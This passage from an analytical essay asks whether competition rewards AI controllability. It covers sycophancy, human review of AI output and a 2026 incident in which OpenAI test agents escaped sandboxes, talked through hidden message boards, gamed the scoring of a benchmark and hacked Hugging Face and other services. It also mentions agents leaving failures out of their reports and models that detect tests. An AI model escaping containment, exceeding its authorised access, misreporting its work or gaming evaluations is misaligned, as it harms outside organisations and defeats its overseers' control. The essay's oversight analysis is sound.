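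Participants liked the accurate version least. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the heavy flatterer. On average, they gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version finished with the right answer 82% of the time. The version without special instructions did so 60% of the time and the heavy flatterer 9%.

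Neither flattering version scored significantly better with participants than the model without special instructions. That model already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral, so there may have been little approval left to gain. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Its participants generally rated supportive but balanced responses as warmest, and heavier flattery lowered the rating in most conditions.

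Together, these experiments suggest that competition pushes assistants towards moderate flattery, because it hurts vendors whose models are either blunt or embarrassingly servile, as GPT-4o briefly was. The version customers prefer need not be the most accurate.

This evidence has limits. Naveed and Fain's accurate version may have lost approval because of its tone rather than its disagreement, in which case a vendor could fix the problem by making it more tactful. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the model's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. All of these experiments were short, and no participant had to pay for an assistant or live with its advice for months.

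Warning people about sycophancy may not solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

### Why companies choose their suppliers

A company that buys AI for its staff has more reason to value accuracy than someone looking for comfort after a quarrel. But there is little public evidence about what companies will pay for, and much of it comes from firms with money at stake. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025 and reported that 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. It also found that performance mattered more than price. "Performance" could include following instructions reliably, but it could equally mean writing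 faster code.

Usage data are more trustworthy than surveys, but they show what buyers do, not why. In *Demand for LLMs*, the economist Andrey Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. New models gained most of their users within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. Buyers like these can quickly leave a badly behaved model, which is one of the conditions under which competition should reward control, but they may not leave for that reason.

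Companies may also buy from a vendor because of its reputation. After Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Those customers were responding to the company's public conduct, from which they learned little about how the model would behave. Customers could punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in in the same way, even though the victim was another company and their own work did not suffer.

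Better evidence would come from contracts and cancellations. A researcher could ask companies that dropped a supplier for their written reasons, or test whether a vendor's sales fell after it published bad alignment results, compared with those of a similar vendor that published none. Until someone does this, the claim that business customers pay extra for alignment rests mostly on what vendors and their investors say.

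### What the market rewards and what it misses

Vendors have a strong reason to make assistants follow instructions, because customers notice when they don't. Vendors have some reason to prevent cheating and overreach, if customers eventually find the damage. They have much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, or faults that make the product look better than it is.

Omissions in an agent's report on its own work are a good example of such a fault. Suppose two agents each complete 90 tasks out of 100 and get stuck on the other ten. One reports all ten problems, while the other reports 100 successes. A customer who checks one task in ten will find, on average, one of the second agent's ten failures, and may still rate it above the honest one. If the vendor then trains its next model on those ratings, it rewards the omission. Competition for good ratings therefore gives vendors little help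 in removing the habit of leaving out obstacles, though GPT-6.2 Astra may have acquired it some other way.

Large buyers are in a better position than individual users to correct this. A company can test agents on tasks it has rigged to fail, count how many failures each one reports, and buy the more honest agent even if staff enjoy using it less. It can also use published outside tests to compare vendors on behaviour that customers would be unlikely to discover before buying. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint. However, a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it.

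## Does human review stay real once it is in place?

A law, an insurer or a large customer can get a company to keep a human reviewer, but getting the company to give that person enough time is much harder. Suppose an AI system sends a loan officer 200 decisions an hour to approve, which leaves her 18 seconds for each. If the business grows and the number rises to 400, she has nine seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, she can properly check 30% of the decisions at first and 15% later.

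If managers put off hiring, the company can lose real review without anyone deciding to abolish it. Checking all 400 decisions properly would take seven officers. A rival that employs only one can charge less and still promise that a person approves every loan, so competition can lead companies to keep a reviewer who has too little time to check them all.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

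Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one business-software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year by using AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

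The company also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each one.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, so the staff as a whole did more real review than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and they approved most of the extra pull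 requests they handled without commenting.

The shortage of reviewer attention affected all code, and reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The company's basic quality measures did not get worse. Developers had to undo about the same share of changes as before. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few problems, or the AI tools caught as many. He and colleagues warn, however, that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. Managers who watch only these measures will see no reason to pay for more human review, and will find out late if they were wrong. The company also put no limit on its staff's use of AI tools, and it is only one company,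 so others may see smaller changes.

Public code shows a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no visible sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. For changes submitted by people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already below average in early 2024, before agents were in use, but it then fell from about 50% to below 30%.

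### Automation bias among doctors

Reviewers who have enough time can still accept a machine's mistakes out of automation bias. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 may have done this under extreme pressure, but doctors also do it when they review written cases in quiet rooms.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six patients. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got error-free advice, and the difference was 14 points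 after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

The comparison group had good AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing that help rather than from trusting bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes clearer evidence that trusting bad advice does harm: in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the participants' baseline. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, so people supervising an agent through hours of complicated work may defer to it too much.

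Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the most experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often such mistakes happen in a hospital.

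Better design can make review more effective without giving the reviewer more time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model. Three pieces of advice contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Other AI models did part of the checking in this design, because their ratings showed the doctors where to look.

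There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with patients, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's content into their notes and found none. That suggests the doctors kept thinking for themselves, but the researchers did not plant errors to test whether the doctors would catch them.

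### Twenty seconds for a target

Armed forces have promised that people will approve their targets, and the best-known account of how such approval can become a formality is from Gaza. Longreads (2024) excerpts journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an AI system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects to kill. One of his sources called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Abraham reports that early in the war, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone.

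The sources are anonymous, and the Israeli military disputes their account. It told reporters that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the two accounts partly agree. Both could be true, since an army can require officers to examine each target independently and give them 20 seconds to do it. Another source had told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". The pressure came from the number of targets. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that such systems generated more targets in a day than people could in a year.

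American forces faced similar pressure in the war with Iran in 2026. They reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other data into a ranked list of targets. Tech Brew reports that identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and apparently takes about 20 with AI. If the lists are equally long, each analyst now has to vouch for about 100 times as many targets.

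During the war, US forces accidentally struck a girls' school. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had been part of a neighbouring military base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target, but Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows targeting now moves faster than people can validate it. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website, so a careful check might well have found the mistake.

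It is less certain that AI played a part in this strike. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how much, US forces used AI tools in Iran. The military may not know either. A spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can work out whether reviewers spend less time on targets that AI suggests, or wrongly approve more of them.

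### A person to take the blame

An organisation can use a reviewer to take the blame for an accident, even if the reviewer had no time to review. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people take the blame for automated systems over which they had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

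Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's designers had left them without the information they needed, and its managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks.

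Blaming the reviewer can weaken companies' incentives to keep review real, even if they didn't plan it. An employer usually remains liable for its staff's mistakes, so having a reviewer seldom saves it from paying compensation. But if the public and investigators concentrate on the person who clicked "approve", managers face fewer questions about why that person had nine seconds to decide, and the vendor faces fewer questions about the product.

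Laws that require a human reviewer can have the same effect, according to Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. His argument has two steps:

1. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong.
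2. The policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say, and both agency and vendor can blame that person later.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both before the agency could start using the algorithm. He does not want to remove people and let the algorithms decide.

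His criticism applies to people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, not to audits, long-term monitoring or off switches. It also doesn't rule out every form of case-by-case review, and the traffic-light trial suggests that some might pass his test. But under his proposal, an agency could no longer satisfy the rule just by employing someone to review decisions.

### From approving to interrupting

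If people are bad at approving every step, they might do better by letting a system run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This arrangement, called a human on the loop, also costs less than having a human in the loop to approve each step. Experienced users of AI agents may be moving toward it on their own.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains data on Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked by default for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action, which leaves little need to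 interrupt, to watching the agent and intervening when it matters.

This is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. The two trends come from separate counts, so they do not show that people interrupt in the sessions they have stopped approving. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% because users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anyone who reached 750 sessions did so less than five months after signing up, averaging at least five a day, and people that keen on a tool may not behave like employees whose managers told them to use it.

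The case against step-by-step approval is stronger. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this alone proves little. Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers did programming tasks. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

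Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Keeping human approval alongside the automatic check would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, while interrupting people all day.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. It had a commercial interest in this result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and they might be more careful with their own company's database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a competitor reached a similar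 conclusion. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of the programming tool Cursor stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

The same users who approve almost every command reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. Plans come up less often than commands and give users something worth thinking about. So people may still provide real review if a product asks them a few important questions and leaves the routine ones to software. Vendors would have good reason to offer this, because it is faster and safer than constant approval.

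A company could test whether monitoring works. It could plant faults in the ordinary work of experienced users, with their general consent, and randomly assign some users to approve every step and others to approve a plan and then monitor. It would count how many faults each group stopped before the agent did something irreversible. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so a person who interrupted at random at that rate would stop about 9% of the faulty ones. Only a much higher rate would be evidence that users were paying attention. The test should run for months, because vigilance fades, and include people who watch several agents at once. Anthropic's study cannot show whether monitoring works because no group in it monitored instead of approving.

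Monitoring would also have to work on long tasks and fast mistakes. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent that deleted PocketOS's databases took nine seconds.

### When the AI outperforms its reviewer

A company that wants accurate decisions can't assume that paying for human review will improve them, because on average a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations. Working together helped when the person was the better partner and hurt when the AI was.

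Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average team at about the 70th percentile of unaided people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. That would put the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. AI agents did almost all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could change. The experiments also cover many kinds of collaboration besides review.

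In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to an AI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when a doctor made the decisions.

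A reviewer can make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects half of these and overturns 1% of the correct ones, so she removes 25 errors and adds about 10. If a better model gets only 10 wrong and she reviews it at the same rates, she removes five errors and still adds about 10, so her review does harm even before counting the cost of her time.

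A company that cares about average accuracy should then stop having people review everything. It might keep human review for particular decisions, such as those where the AI is known to be weak or where a doctor has information about the patient that the system lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this was a correlation and the experiments differed in other ways.

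A company may want a human reviewer even after review has stopped being useful, whether to satisfy a regulator, preserve its insurance or take the blame. A reviewer hired for those reasons doesn't need time to check the machine's decisions, and a manager who knows that the machine is usually right will be reluctant to provide any.

Demand for controllability is more likely to last than demand for human review. A retailer whose pricing agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff may still want to freeze all prices during an emergency, change the agent's objectives when its strategy changes, or stop the agent after a supplier warns of a security flaw. Its staff don't have to be better than the agent at setting prices for the retailer to do these things, but someone has to notice when they are needed, and staff who no longer set or check prices may gradually lose the knowledge to notice.

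## Does the argument hold for the most capable AI systems?

A retailer that buys a pricing agent can demand a freeze button and change suppliers if the button doesn't work. It has much less influence over what the supplier does before the sale. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and test their most capable models before customers see them, and never sell some of them. If a model gets out of control during training or testing, the developer's own staff are best placed to stop it.

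Competition gives the developer little reason to prevent such a failure if buyers cannot find the fault before they buy, if outsiders suffer the harm, or if being first is worth more than the expected loss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, and the incident offers some evidence on all three problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet.

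According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they ran their own code and took a limited amount of private data.

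Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then reasoned that the scoring software might reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

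The worry was mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others refused to take part.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared service and knocked it out. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders of that response did not know the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

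OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. So the company had much of the controllability it needed but lacked oversight. Switching off refusals made sense in a test of what the models could do, but there was no such reason to leave out the monitor, because watching an agent doesn't weaken it. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all such tests of its more capable models.

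Customers had better protection. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This partly supports the claim that markets reward control, because OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards on the product it sold, where a failure would drive customers away, and weaker ones on work that customers never saw.

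### Who bore the harm?

OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and then investigate it. Its first attempts to investigate failed because commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech news report. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the agents had stolen no critical data.

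The agents also took over part of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's models had also affected outsiders before the July tests. In June, a model in training was asked to find how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin complaints. When it could not find the figures, it gained non-public access to a government statistics service, ran commands there, and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records. The company apologised in September and admitted it should have told the authorities sooner. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier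 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These organisations had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, and most of the damage was probably too small to matter to OpenAI financially. If 100 organisations each spent $50,000 on investigation and repairs, reimbursing them all would cost OpenAI $5 million, or 0.05% of the $10 billion it earned that quarter. Compensation of that size would give the company almost no reason to slow its research. A lawsuit over a much larger loss might, but only after the loss had happened.

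### Faults that buyers cannot find

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A company that wrote software with Sol would have had little reason to expect this, because the product it used had other safeguards.

A successful trial is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is in a trial, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of doing. The Hugging Face agents went further and reasoned at length about how the test would score them, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, and their behaviour changed with what they believed about the scoring. In July this made them behave far worse, but a model with the same habit could behave better in a test than in actual use.

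Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault. A buyer runs a test that every sound model passes and half of the faulty ones fail. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that faulty models detect the test 80% of the time and behave well when they do. A model that passes then has about a 9% chance of being faulty. A buyer who learns so little from the test will pay nearly the same for a faulty model as for a sound one, so a developer that spends months removing the fault may never recover the cost.

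Expert investigators could learn more than a buyer can, but only with extensive help from the developer. METR told The Decoder that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data (*After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The August investigation was much narrower, as OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their remit excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after those dates, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators took no payment, and they praised OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 records that included the models' raw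 reasoning.

In October the same two organisations published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Reviews like this could let buyers compare developers on faults they could not find themselves, but for now a careless developer can refuse to be reviewed.

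### Did customers punish OpenAI?

OpenAI's sales appear to have grown less than press reports first suggested. Those reports, which relied on unnamed sources, put its annualised revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a whole year) at over $40 billion in August and nearly $70 billion in late September. The Financial Times later obtained documents shared with OpenAI's backers that put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

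The missing $20 billion has two possible explanations, and under both, most of the apparent surge never happened. A source told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says that OpenAI told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and that the investors applied this growth to a baseline of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

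Even the corrected figures don't show customers leaving OpenAI in large numbers. Its revenue in the third quarter, which began two weeks before the break-in became public, was nearly 50% higher than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue at Anthropic, its main rival, grew by about 47% to $17 billion. If many customers had switched to Anthropic because of the break-in, the two growth rates would probably have differed more. However, Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it had its own safety problems that summer and the companies count revenue differently.

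OpenAI's growth stopped in the autumn. At the end of November its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter blamed the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. Sales had surged in September after the launch of GPT-6. That timing suggests customers cared much more about how good the newest model was than about what an unreleased one had done to Hugging Face.

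They may have been acting sensibly, since the incident did not affect their own data or work. Some loss of trust could still be missing from the totals. OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively at the time, which may have kept customers who would otherwise have left. Many business contracts also last a year or more, so a buyer who lost confidence in July might not be able to leave until 2027. Separating these effects would require renewal rates for customers who knew about the incident and for similar customers who did not, and no such figures are public.

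Investors have become warier. OpenAI had sought a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, but its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, still well above the $852 billion of earlier in the year. It has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027. In September Sam Altman, its chief executive, cited safety concerns when he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". But investors also had reason to worry about OpenAI's heavy losses and its promises to buy around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade.

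There is just as little sign that calling for caution brings in money. On 1 December the investment firm Wedbush said it did not expect a safety letter by Amodei to have much near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or its need for computing power, according to a related story on EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

### Two ways to read the pauses

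Developers slowed training for the sake of control in 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and said the work had come "at significant cost". It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

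In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause. Anthropic had announced its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That pause covered some of its riskier training and lasted several weeks.

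But the same companies showed they did not expect to hold back alone for long. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for external evaluators in the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and Altman promised to match it, but the other two need rivals to agree. AI company employees also called for slower development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

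On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

| What developers did | As evidence that they value control | As evidence that competition will not supply it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training twice | It delayed its research with no rule binding its rivals to do the same | It stopped only after its agents had got loose, and resumed within weeks |
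| Anthropic dropped its pledge | It could still choose to pause, and later did | It would no longer promise to pause with a rival close behind |
| Amodei called for pacing | The head of a leading developer wants to slow down | He asks for coordination because slowing down alone could cost a developer its lead |
| Six companies signed the accord | They accepted outside audits | They accepted no limit on speed and no penalties |

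OpenAI's two pauses are evidence against the view that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. The company had an immediate commercial reason to pause, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or a ban on releasing its next model.

An 11-day pause does a developer little competitive harm, though. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people estimate downloadable models are three to six months behind the leading closed ones. Eleven days would use up between 6% and 12% of such a lead. A year would use up the whole lead and let competitors overtake. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, if it has one, is presumably much shorter. So the pauses show that developers will give up days or weeks for control, and Anthropic's change of policy suggests that at least one developer doubts it could give up much more.

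Calls to slow the whole industry may also be self-interested. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in revenue when Amodei published his essay, and a shared limit on the pace of development tends to protect the leader. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but this possible conflict of interest is a reason to let someone other than the leading developers set the limit.

### Would self-interest be enough?

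Optimists can reasonably reply that a selfish developer that understood the danger would invest heavily in control. The developer's own computers are the first thing an uncontrolled model can reach, so the developer is usually the first victim. For example, by 19 July OpenAI's agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A developer would also gain little from building a very powerful AI system that nobody can control.

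The changes OpenAI made in response to the incident support this, and no law required them. The company has tightened its sandboxes, restricted internet access and begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic eventually.

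But OpenAI was also the first victim when its agents knocked out a shared service on 4 July, and that early harm did not protect Hugging Face a week later. The outage looked like an ordinary security problem, and staff treated it as one. Early harm to the developer is useful only if somebody recognises what caused it. The harm also has to be survivable, because a company cannot learn from a first serious failure that is irreversible.

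In the largest disasters, the developer bears only a small share of the loss, even if it loses everything. Suppose skipping some safety work is worth $20 billion to a developer valued at $1.25 trillion, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. The developer can't lose more than its entire value, so its expected cost is at most $12.5 billion, and it gains by skipping the work.

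Executives also care about their own lives and families, which a company's valuation doesn't include. How careful this makes them depends on how likely they think a disaster is. The least worried developer may determine how fast the others move, because they have to decide whether to let it get ahead. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does.

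Gan's model shows that a race can continue even when nobody underestimates anything, because each lab wants to arrive first. His common rule sets the pace that would be best for the labs as a group. That rule leaves out losses to everyone else, so the best pace for society could be slower.

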